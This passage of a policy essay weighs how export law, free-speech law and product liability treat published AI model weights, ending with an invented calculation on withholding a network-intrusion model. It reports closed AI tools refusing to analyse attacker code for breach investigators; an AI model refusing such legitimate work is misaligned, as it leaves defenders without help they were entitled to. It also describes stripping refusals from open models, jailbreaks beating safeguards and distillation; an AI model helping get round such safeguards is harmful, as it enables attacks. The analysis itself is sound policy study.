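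A control on all use has weaker support. For foreigners inside the United States, the rules apply only if technology or source code is "released." Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule where the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service that its rules do not cover. Someone who asks Fable 5 to repair a spreadsheet formula gets the formula but learns nothing about the weights. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology from abroad. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law probably does not cover such use.

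The department also seems to have chosen a provision that fits poorly. The rule it cited covers military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the department restricted citizens of every foreign country.

The department's best reply relies on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If a foreign laboratory can train a good imitation of Fable 5 by asking it enough questions, then using the model may reveal the technology behind it. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing source code, the text a programmer writes, with object code, the version a computer executes. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a patient engineer can work back from object code to the source. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a release under the rule.

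The comparison is not exact, because distillation can copy a model's abilities without recovering its weights, and software can send most of the queries. But distillation requires an enormous number of answers, which is a good reason to limit how many requests each customer can make, as Shevlane suggested, rather than bar all foreigners, including those who have only one question.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that individual answers are the controlled items. If Fable 5 explained how to build intrusion software that the export rules cover, the explanation might be "information necessary" to develop a controlled item, and the user would certainly have received it. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter named the models but no particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Answers the model has not yet given also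 provide only potential access. A ban on all foreign use would then be a precaution, which the department could justify only by showing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers.

If export law treated a model's answers as the controlled item, it would come close to the information framing, because officials would have to judge what a reader could learn from them. This would do little to control published models. A user abroad can run the weights on a local machine and produce the answers there, so no American company has exported them.

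Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law forbids the president to restrict. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, leaving little for the court to vacate. No ruling on the merits has been reported, so whether answering a prompt is an export remains an open question in US law.

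On October 16, 2026, China's government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore need permission to install a restricted model on a server in Singapore, but not to let users in Singapore query it on a server in Shanghai.

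The Chinese draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, much as the American entry 4E091 excluded published weights. Future open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that Chinese officials want some say before a new model becomes public. If the final rules work that way, they will cover a model's initial public release, which 4E091 did not.

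### Whether publishing weights is speech

Anyone asking a US court to strike down a ban on publishing weights has to show that publishing them is speech, that the ban restricts what they express, not just what they do, and that the government's reasons are too weak to justify it. Both sides rely largely on older software cases.

The best-known case began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Encryption was then under export control, and the State Department refused permission for both the source code and a paper describing the method. Bernstein sued. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that the trial court ruled for him and treated even object code as protected language. An appeals panel also ruled for him, but only on source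 code, because cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. Before it could rule, the government let Bernstein post his work. The panel's opinion has no legal force, though people still cite it for the slogan "code is speech".

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that could unlock copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that the First Amendment applied to the code but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was content-neutral and affected speech only incidentally.

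Courts have faced a similar question about design files for 3D-printed guns. In 2016 a majority of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, left in place restrictions on distributing such files, and a dissenting judge relied on *Corley*. A gun file is arguably closer to speech than weights are, since an engineer can study the shape of each part, though a printer can also make the gun for someone who has never looked at the design.

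The law professor Orin Kerr thought the reasoning in *Junger* covered far too much. In his example, the best way for an inventor to explain how a new padlock works is to hand one over and let the other person take it apart. By the court's logic, the padlock would then be speech about padlocks, and robbing a bank would be speech about bank robbery. Similarly, anyone who downloads GPT-2 can learn about it by experimenting with it, but that cannot be enough to make the file speech, because every tool would then qualify.

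Rozenshtein concludes that code counts as speech only when its role in communicating between people outweighs its role in running a machine. He argues that weights fall well short of this test because they mainly instruct a computer to perform inference. A programmer can read a short program and see what it does, but nobody can do this with billions of numbers. In the Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, he, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield added that no human writes weights. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also treat sharing weights as conduct.

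The point about readability depends partly on model size. Anyone can read the trained weights of the toy spam filter, where 0.9 means that exclamation marks count somewhat towards spam and −2.9 means that a known sender counts heavily against it. Researchers are also building tools for interpreting larger models, so a legal rule that assumes nobody can understand weights could weaken over time. The point about use is more durable, since better tools would not change why most people download weights.

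Export officials treat handing source code to a foreigner as a deemed export, and courts protect source code as speech, in both cases because people can read it and learn from it. Rozenshtein compares weights to object code for speech purposes, but calls them "the actual technology item itself" for export purposes. Both can be right, because the export rules depend on whether information is useful for making or using something, while the speech cases depend on whether people communicate with it. But if a court applied the object code comparison to export law, a company might be able to hand its weights to a foreign employee without making a deemed export, even though Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both think the export rules fit best in that situation.

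### The case for stronger protection

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, takes the opposite view of language models in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He separates the algorithms that a computer executes from the weights, which are data. He thinks courts should usually treat algorithms like other instructions and give them weaker protection. But he argues that a language model's weights encode a huge collection of human speech, and that the people who chose the collection exercised editorial judgement, as an anthology's editor does. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that compiling other people's speech can be expressive even when algorithms help to do it. Paradis adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's.

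Paradis does not think weights must be readable to be protected as speech. Nobody can read the etching on a CD, yet the government cannot freely ban the music on it. But a CD player plays back a recording that a particular band made, whereas a language model mostly produces sentences that nobody wrote. Paradis accepts this difference but doubts that it matters, since the Supreme Court protects instrumental music, which has no literal meaning.

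His comparison fits part of what a model holds, such as the nearly complete *Harry Potter* that Cooper and colleagues extracted from Llama. It fits a model's general abilities much less well, and those are what a government would usually want to control. The argument about editing also depends on why a developer chose the data. Training a model on one news channel may express a point of view, but removing hacking data from training, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, is more like making a tool less dangerous.

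Other defenders of AI speech base their case on the model's answers. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects people's right to receive ideas, whatever the source, and a company's editorial choices about training data and guardrails. The right to receive ideas would help people if a ban kept them from using a model at all. Rozenshtein concedes this, and notes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because its object code is not speech. But most people use hosted models, so a ban on publishing weights would take little away from them.

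Weights might also deserve protection as scientific data. Geologists publish raw seismograph output for one another even though it means nothing to most people, and Paradis assumes that a model of protein folding would get whatever protection such data has. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, and seldom as a description of the world. That is true of most downloads, but less true of researchers who study how a model works inside and use the file as evidence, just as geologists use seismograph readings. A government could partly answer their claim by offering supervised access, but some would want to publish the weights along with their conclusions.

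### What the government would have to prove

If a court accepted Paradis's view, it would apply strict scrutiny. The government would need a compelling interest, and the ban would have to be narrowly tailored to it. If the court thought the ban was aimed at what weights do, it would more likely apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would then need an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the ban could burden speech no more than that interest required.

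Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein think a safety law should face intermediate scrutiny at most. They were defending a 2024 California bill, which the governor later vetoed, that would have restricted the most advanced models unless their developers could reasonably rule out extremely hazardous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. They compare the bill to a ban on open fires in a dry year, which temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies but is meant only to prevent wildfires. They agree, however, that courts should strike down a law against models that criticise the government.

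Marginal risk would matter under either test. If attackers can already download equally good models, a ban on release burdens whatever speech is involved while doing little to prevent attacks, so even an important state interest might not justify it. Evidence about marginal risk would therefore help both a developer deciding whether to withhold weights and a judge deciding whether the state may require it.

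Lawyers still disagree about how much regulation of model weights the courts would allow. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections anyway. Such a system could survive whichever way a court eventually rules.

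The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. A censor had to decide quickly and could stop a film only by going to court and proving its case. The June order on Anthropic's models worked in almost the opposite way. Lutnick imposed it by private letter with immediate effect, and Anthropic had to satisfy the department before it could offer the models again.

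### Orders, choices and labels

The First Amendment restricts governments, so it does not stop a developer from withholding its own weights. OpenAI needed no legal justification for holding back GPT-2 in 2019. A ruling that publishing weights is speech would make it harder for a state to order a developer to withhold them. It would also make it harder for a state to order publication, because the Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak.

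Government pressure makes it harder to tell an order from a choice. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 before Lutnick sent the letter. Had the company agreed, its decision would have looked voluntary, but its refusal led to an export order within days. The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf, so whether weights count as speech could matter even without a formal ban.

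Legal categories are a poor measure of danger. Under 4E091, publishing a model's weights would have freed them from licensing while making them easier to misuse. In speech law, too, legal protection doesn't depend on safety alone. *Corley* upheld restrictions on a program that it treated as speech, and the trial court in *Bernstein* protected an encryption program that the government considered a threat to national security. A ruling that weights are speech would affect how strong the government's reasons for restricting them must be, but someone would still have to find out what the model can do.

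## Weights as a product

Product safety starts by asking whether the company that supplied a product took enough care, a question lawyers can skip when they classify weights as speech or as technology. In this sense, a product is something one party supplies and others have to trust because they can't easily check it themselves. Someone who buys an electric heater doesn't take it apart to inspect the wiring, so the law holds the manufacturer responsible for the wiring. Similarly, nobody who downloads a model can inspect its billions of weights.

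### What a product analysis asks

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The defect may be in a single unit, such as a heater that leaves the factory with a loose wire, or in the design, such as one that makes every heater of that type overheat. Every download of a weights file is an exact copy, so any defect is in the design unless the file is corrupted.

A manufacturer also has to allow for foreseeable misuse. People dry socks on heaters even when the manual tells them not to, so a designer can add a switch that cuts the power when the heater gets too hot. After a fire, a court may ask whether such a safer design was feasible, meaning that it would have prevented the fire without making the heater useless or unaffordable. Warnings help only with dangers that people can avoid once they know about them. After the sale, a responsible manufacturer tracks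 accidents, tells owners about new dangers and, if necessary, recalls the heaters.

These questions fit some AI harms better than others. If a model outputs an insulin dose for a diabetic that is ten times too high, it has malfunctioned, like a heater that catches fire. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the model has worked as the user intended. An analyst who calls that model defective has to argue that a safe model would have refused and that the developer could have built one that kept refusing.

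### Weights as an asset

Weights are also a commercial product. A company that sells hosted access will lose customers if rivals can download the same model and offer it for less. This is a good business reason to withhold the weights, but it applies equally to a harmless model. A company can also have both safety and commercial reasons for the same decision, as OpenAI did when it offered GPT-3 only as a hosted service.

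Outsiders can look for evidence of a company's motives in situations where safety and revenue favour different decisions. Once people can download equally capable models, withholding weights does less for safety but still protects revenue for as long as customers pay. A company that still withholds a model after open ones have overtaken it is therefore probably protecting revenue. A company worried about misuse would also restrict hosted access to its most dangerous abilities and give up some sales, as Anthropic did by offering Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. It could state in advance what evidence would lead it to publish the weights, and let outsiders check that evidence. None of these signs is conclusive, since exclusivity can also be good advertising.

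Google's handling of its conversational model LaMDA shows how hard it is to infer a company's motives. According to the plaintiff's account, summarised in the court order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida case about a chatbot app, two engineers asked Google to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The engineers left and founded Character Technologies. In 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal that licensed the company's model and brought the engineers back. The plaintiff alleged that they had set up the company to bypass Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Google may simply have thought its early concerns had been dealt with.

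The judge held that, if the allegations were true, Google's internal research on the model's dangers could show that Google knew the app was defective. If a company writes down its safety reasons for withholding a model, plaintiffs may therefore use them against it if the technology later reaches the public another way. That gives the company some incentive to describe the decision as commercial.

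A commercial motive behind a safety argument is a reason to ask for evidence, though it does not make the argument wrong. *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024), which the digital rights group submitted to NTIA, argues that companies that keep models closed to capture more commercial value should also take more responsibility for the models' safety.

### Mushrooms, charts and chatbots

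In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, which had bought copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text. A federal appeals court ruled for Putnam in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991).

Judge Joseph Sneed, who wrote the opinion, said that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defect even if it took all possible care. Sneed accepted that this discourages some innovation in physical goods, but thought the loss would be much worse for ideas, because few people would write about cutting down trees or keeping bees if they had to pay for every reader's accident. The plaintiffs suggested limiting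 strict liability to instructions for dangerous activities, but Sneed thought that line would be too hard to draw. He also held that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts.

The plaintiffs had a better argument from aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products, including one that left out the highest land near a landing site. Sneed compared a chart to a compass, which can be defective because it leads its owner over a cliff, not only because it explodes in their hand. He thought the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. He added that software might belong with charts and compasses if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed".

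By this test, weights are closer to the compass, because nobody reads them and users rely on a machine to work out an answer. But the answer is usually in words, and a chatbot that calls a deadly mushroom edible misleads its user much as Putnam's book misled its readers. The charts in the chart cases were also wrong. An accurate chart doesn't become defective when a smuggler uses it, so these cases give little support for calling a model defective because it gave a criminal competent help.

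In *Garcia*, a court applied the distinction to a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son became attached to characters on Character Technologies' app and died by suicide in 2024. She sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, holding that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included a lack of age checks, no way to report problems, and characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway drew on an earlier Florida ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. The plaintiff in that case had been hit by a driver and claimed that the app had distracted the driver.

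Goldman calls the line between the app and its ideas illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does, and because design is part of a developer's expression. He has a point about the characters' mannerisms, which consist largely of words, but an age check is easier to separate from what a character says.

A weights file has no age check or reporting button, since those belong to the app built around it. Nearly everything an injured person could call a defect in the file is a tendency to produce certain outputs. *Garcia* is therefore much stronger support for treating a finished chatbot as a product than for treating the weights as one.

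The part of the ruling about Google is more relevant to open weights. Garcia argued that Google had made a component of the app, and Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported that this claim could proceed too. Conway said the claim could not rest only on Character Technologies' use of technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had built the underlying model and supplied computing services tailored to Character Technologies. A developer of open weights falls between these situations. It supplies the model itself, not just a published method, but may never have heard of the company that puts the model in an app.

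*Garcia* was only a trial court's decision about whether claims could proceed, and the court assumed the plaintiff's allegations were true. The National Law Review notes that the court refused in July 2025 to certify an immediate appeal. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed the decision. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), courts are nevertheless extending to chatbots the focus on design they developed in social media cases.

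In February 2026 a California judge grouped at least nine lawsuits against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in one of them argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. In April a federal judge let another suit over two deaths continue, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) indicates that he did so because the state cases would not resolve all its claims. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against the company in October.

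The companies still contest the basic distinction. In a motion to dismiss a suit about its Gemini chatbot, Google argued that complaints about the chatbot's design were really complaints about its output, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). Some plaintiffs avoid the issue by using the law that governs information. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over allegedly false statements by its Bard chatbot. Sneed had listed libel among the remedies still available for words. All these cases concern company-hosted chatbots, so they don't establish who is liable for a model that people run themselves.

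### The EU's new liability rules

EU lawmakers have settled much of what American courts still dispute. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Manufacturers must compensate people injured by a defective product even if nobody proves carelessness, and they can't avoid this with a contract. Public Knowledge explains that American courts have generally let software companies disclaim liability in their licences.

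The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it is on a user's device or in the cloud, so a hosted chatbot counts. Information is not a product, and neither are the contents of e-books and media files or "the mere source code of software". However, a file that controls a machine, such as a design for a 3D printer, is a product if someone supplies it commercially.

The directive doesn't mention model weights. Weights seem closer to software than to an e-book or source code because they can cause damage when a computer runs them, which is one of the reasons lawmakers gave for covering software. A company might argue that weights are only information without a program to run them. Even then, a court could treat the weights as a component of the system that uses them, since components can be intangible.

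To avoid hampering research, the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software on an open repository does not by itself count as making it available on the market. A university laboratory that publishes a model with its code under an open licence would probably qualify for the exemption.

A company that releases only weights may have more trouble, because the directive describes free software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and redistribute. The law firm Cooley notes in *Unlocking the Weights* that developers increasingly write their own licences for open weights. Some of these licences limit commercial use or forbid customers to train a competing model. Garcia and colleagues compared releasing weights alone to giving away a finished program as freeware, which is not open source.

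The directive also covers products that businesses supply free of charge as part of a commercial activity, such as a sponsorship campaign. If a company publishes its weights for free and sells hosted access to the same model, the release advertises the paid service, so the company would struggle to present it as non-commercial. The answer is less clear for a chip maker that gives models away to increase demand for chips, or for a company that only hopes to attract staff. The directive gives a price, or personal data used for purposes such as advertising, as examples of commercial supply. Courts would have to decide whether these more indirect benefits also count.

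Products on the market before the start date stay under the 1985 rules. These probably include Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November 2026. But a substantially modified version that a company markets in 2027 would be a new product.

The directive allows people, but not companies, to claim compensation for a limited range of harms, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that isn't used only for work. If an attacker used an open model to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient whose condition worsened could try to claim against the developer, but the hospital could not claim its lost income under these rules.

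The patient would still have to show that the model was defective. Courts have to consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes mistakes by distracted adults and the predictable behaviour of children. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, describe foreseeable use in terms of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". An attack on a hospital is predictable but not lawful. However, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. If a smart lock has a flaw that lets any burglar open it, the maker can't reduce its liability by blaming the burglar. The directive doesn't settle the harder question of whether a model that helps the burglar is itself defective.

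Some of its rules on evidence would help the patient. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect once the patient shows that one is likely, though the developer can rebut the presumption. The patient doesn't have to explain how the model works.

### Proposals in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law for defective design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. A company that deploys someone else's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

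The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That seems to include an AI agent breaking into a company's computers while carrying out a harmless request. It is less clear whether it includes a break-in that a criminal told the agent to carry out, since the criminal intended it.

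### The product case for withholding

A developer who thinks of weights as a product could argue for withholding them from four premises:

1. By publishing the weights, the developer would supply a product and owe a duty to the people it might injure.
2. Allowing for foreseeable changes and misuse, the model would be less safe than those people are entitled to expect.
3. A feasible safer alternative exists, such as hosted access.
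4. Warnings and later corrections would not make up the difference.

If these are true, the developer should keep the weights private at least until it has a safer version, even if they contain no secrets. The existence of similar models is also a weaker excuse for release than under the capability framing, since a ladder maker can't justify a weak rung by pointing out that another shop's ladders have them too.

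### Who counts as the manufacturer

Responsibility becomes harder to assign after a model's weights are published. Suppose a company publishes a model, a hobbyist trains away its refusals and posts the result, and a start-up puts that version in a companionship app that harms a user. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source web software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each should answer for the choices they controlled. He compares this to road safety, where the law sets duties for carmakers, drivers and bars that serve visibly drunk customers.

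| Who | What they control | Likely position under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training, testing and the decision to publish | Liable for defects present at release, if the release was commercial |
| Hobbyist who posts a modified version | The modification | Not liable if the activity is non-commercial |
| Start-up that builds the app | Age checks, tools and monitoring | Liable for the app, including a defective model inside it |
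| Injured user | Their own use of the app | May get less compensation if their own fault contributed |

If the hobbyist were a business, they could count as the manufacturer of the modified model, because the directive gives this status to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it. This rule seems to protect the original developer, but the definitions leave two problems.

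A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. Under the recitals, merely making it technically possible to add a component is not consent. But an open licence normally gives everyone permission to modify the model, so an injured person could argue that the developer remained responsible.

The other problem is how to define a substantial modification. Where product safety rules set no threshold, the change must increase or alter the risk in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. A careful developer tests what happens when people remove the refusals, as Tse and colleagues recommend. Its risk assessment then foresees the change, so the hobbyist's version might not count as a new product. Read literally, the rule could leave a careful developer with more responsibility for models stripped of their refusals than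 a developer that never considered the possibility. A court would presumably try to avoid rewarding carelessness, but it would have to read something into the definition to do so.

Companies that run open models themselves also take on duties a hosting provider would otherwise have. Cooley warns that they have to manage access, monitor use and maintain safeguards, often without a promise from the developer to cover claims about harmful outputs. This division of responsibility is reasonable for the start-up's app, but it does little about an attacker who runs the model alone, because there is no responsible business between the developer and the victim.

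### Safeguards that users can remove

A table saw with a removable blade guard is safer than one without a guard, because most owners leave the guard on and it prevents some injuries. Refusals in a published model work similarly. They can protect a teenager who asks an ordinary chatbot about self-harm, since the teenager is unlikely to fine-tune the model first, but they do little against a criminal who wants to remove them.

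Removable safeguards therefore count as a safer design against accidents and impulsive misuse, and leaving them out would be hard to defend. A court or safety reviewer should look for something more durable against deliberate attacks. Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, adds little to the cost of training and is harder to undo, so a developer that skipped it would be easier to criticise than one that used it before publishing the weights.

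Hosted access is less obviously a safer design of the same product. A motorcycle isn't defective just because a car is safer, since a motorcycle does things that a car can't. Open weights likewise have uses that hosted access can't replace. Hosted access is most plausible as a feasible safer alternative when users mainly want answers, and least plausible when they need the model itself. If the possible harm is severe enough, it may still be right to withhold the weights, but the argument is then that the product is too dangerous to release in any form that people can download.

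### Recall when copies remain

Open weights cannot be taken back once published, so a recall could consist only of warning users, removing the official download, asking large hosting companies to switch models and publishing a corrected version. These steps would help only responsible users.

The EU directive partly allows for this. A manufacturer can remain liable if it fails to supply updates needed for safety, but not if the owner fails to install them. The directive creates no general duty to provide updates. A developer that promptly published a correction would therefore have a good defence against claims based on missing updates, even if thousands of people kept the old file. It could still be liable for a defect present from the start.

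Developers can't effectively recall published weights, just as a bakery can't recall bread that people have eaten. The problem is harder with weights because people can copy them. This is a reason to do more testing before publishing weights, as a bakery checks its ingredients before baking. It becomes a reason to withhold them when the tests reveal a serious danger, or when the developer can't test well enough to rule one out.

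Warnings are not a substitute for a recall. The directive states that a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing every possible side effect. A warning also reaches only the model's user, and the model may harm someone else.

### Whether liability would end free releases

Many supporters of open weights worry that developers would stop publishing them if they had to pay for harm. If people download a model ten million times and one download in a million leads to $5 million of damage, the total is $50 million, or $5 per download. A company that sells a model could add $5 to the price, but a developer that gives it away can't recover the money that way. Goldman fears that component liability would push developers to offer only their own closed services, leaving even fewer companies in control of the industry.

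A supporter of liability can reply that if the developer doesn't pay the $5, the victims bear it. This is the usual argument for making manufacturers pay, and it works well for a company that publishes weights to win customers for its hosted service. It works less well for a laboratory that gives a model away and earns nothing from the hospitals, schools and researchers it helps. If the laboratory has to pay for all the harm but receives almost none of the benefit, it may withhold models that would do more good than harm.

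The EU's exemption for non-commercial free software addresses much of this worry. It also protects a start-up's customers, because a business that builds a free model into its product is liable for the model's defects. But if a person runs the free model directly and injures someone, the victim may have nobody else to sue, and that person may be anonymous or unable to pay.

Public Knowledge proposed a different compromise, in which developers of open models could have them tested and certified before release and in return would face the lenient rules that ordinary software has enjoyed. Developers who skipped certification would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harm. This would reward testing before release, when it does the most good, but small developers would need an affordable test, and a certificate would mean little if the tests missed capabilities that fine-tuning could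 bring out.

Liability also works only up to the amount that a developer can pay. A company can compensate a few injured users, but none could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and a developer abroad may never appear in court. For harms on that scale, the threat of a lawsuit gives developers too little reason to be careful. Buytaert, who wants publication to remain the default, would let governments block a release if it would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. That test depends on what the model can do and what people can already get elsewhere, so for the worst harms he relies on the same questions as the capability framing.

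## How each framing changes the decision to withhold

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. The developer can publish the weights now, or wait until another company publishes an equally good open model, which it expects in six months. Criminals attempt 50 attacks a month on the kind of network the model can break into, or 300 over those six months. The developer thinks the benefits of publishing now would outweigh at most 10 extra successful attacks. All numbers in this example and its variations below are invented.

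### One release and three answers

An analyst using the capability framing asks how much more often attackers succeed when they run the model. The answer is 10 percentage points, so withholding the weights would prevent

300 × 0.10 = 30 successful attacks.

That is more than 10, so the developer should withhold.

An analyst using the information framing concludes that the 10 points come only from facts the model supplies, such as which old routers have known flaws, and that 90% of attackers already have those facts. The other 10% make 30 of the 300 attempts, and only they gain anything. Withholding would prevent

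30 × 0.10 = 3 successful attacks,

so the developer should publish.

An analyst using the product framing accepts the figure of 30 attacks and asks whether the developer could supply something safer. The developer could publish the model with safeguards that hold in 60% of attempts, which would prevent 18 of the 30 attacks without any withholding. The remaining 12 slightly exceed the developer's own limit, so it should improve the safeguards or wait.

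The information analyst and the capability analyst disagree about whether the model would help an attacker who already knows about the routers. The capability analyst expects that attacker to still gain 10 points, because the model can carry out part of the attack, while the information analyst expects no gain. The developer could find out who is right by giving the facts to two groups of testers and the model to only one of them.

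### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how many successful attacks withholding would prevent. In the product column, these are the attacks that would get past the safeguards.

| Change to the invented numbers | Capability | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30: withhold | 3: publish | 12: withhold |
| Equivalent model is one month away, not six | 5: publish | 0.5: publish | 2: publish |
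| 20% of attackers have the facts, not 90% | 30: withhold | 24: withhold | 12: withhold |
| Safeguards hold in 80% of attempts, not 60% | 30: withhold | 3: publish | 6: publish |
| Criminals make 200 attempts a month, not 50 | 120: withhold | 12: withhold | 48: withhold |

If the equivalent model arrives sooner, both verdicts that favoured withholding are reversed. Six months is a realistic gap for hacking, since AISI put the lag of open models at four to seven months. But the gap depends on what other companies and governments decide. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that China has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. If China made its companies keep their best models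 private, an American developer could protect people for much longer by withholding its own.

A product analyst might reject the verdict for the one-month gap, because people will keep using the developer's model after a rival's appears. Criminals would make 600 attempts over a year, and the model would add 600 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 24 successes that its safeguards failed to stop. Attackers could have used the rival's model for most of these, but a supplier is still responsible for what its own product does.

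The 60% figure for safeguards is generous by the standards of recent open models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.AI's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but anyone with the weights can repeat the GLM-5.3 test. At best, safeguards that held 36% of the time would leave about 19 of the 30 invented attacks.

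Attackers can also try again. If each of three tries has an independent 60% chance of failing, all three fail 21.6% of the time (0.6³), so the safeguards prevent about 6 attacks instead of 18. If someone posts a copy with the safeguards removed, the safeguards may prevent almost no attacks.

### What the sum leaves out

The largest omission is a direct estimate of the benefit of publishing, which is reflected only in the limit of 10 attacks. A developer that thought hospitals, schools and small firms would gain much more from the model might set the limit at 35, and then even the capability framing would favour publication. The calculation cannot determine which limit is right, because that requires weighing benefits such as a clinic's cheaper record-keeping against harms such as the theft of other people's data.

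Defensive use of the weights could offset the harm from publishing them. Suppose 60 of the 300 attacks (20%) succeed without the model, and publication raises this to 90 (30%). If defenders could use the published weights to stop a third of those 90, 60 would still succeed, so withholding would not reduce the number of successful attacks. If they could stop half, only 45 would succeed, and publishing would make people safer. An analyst should count only what defenders gain from having the weights themselves, since many could use the same model through hosted access.

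Hosted access sometimes fails investigators. The Next Web reports that after a breach at Hugging Face, closed American tools refused to analyse the attacker's code. Investigators instead used GLM-5.2, an open model, to do the forensic work and review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. A hosted provider could fix this by loosening restrictions for verified investigators, but these investigators needed help immediately.

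Withholding can also give defenders time. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations at first, and Fasano and colleagues credit that programme with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They say that GLM-5.3 has similarly strong abilities and arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. The invented sum also leaves out this head start, because it assumes that defences stay the same for six months.

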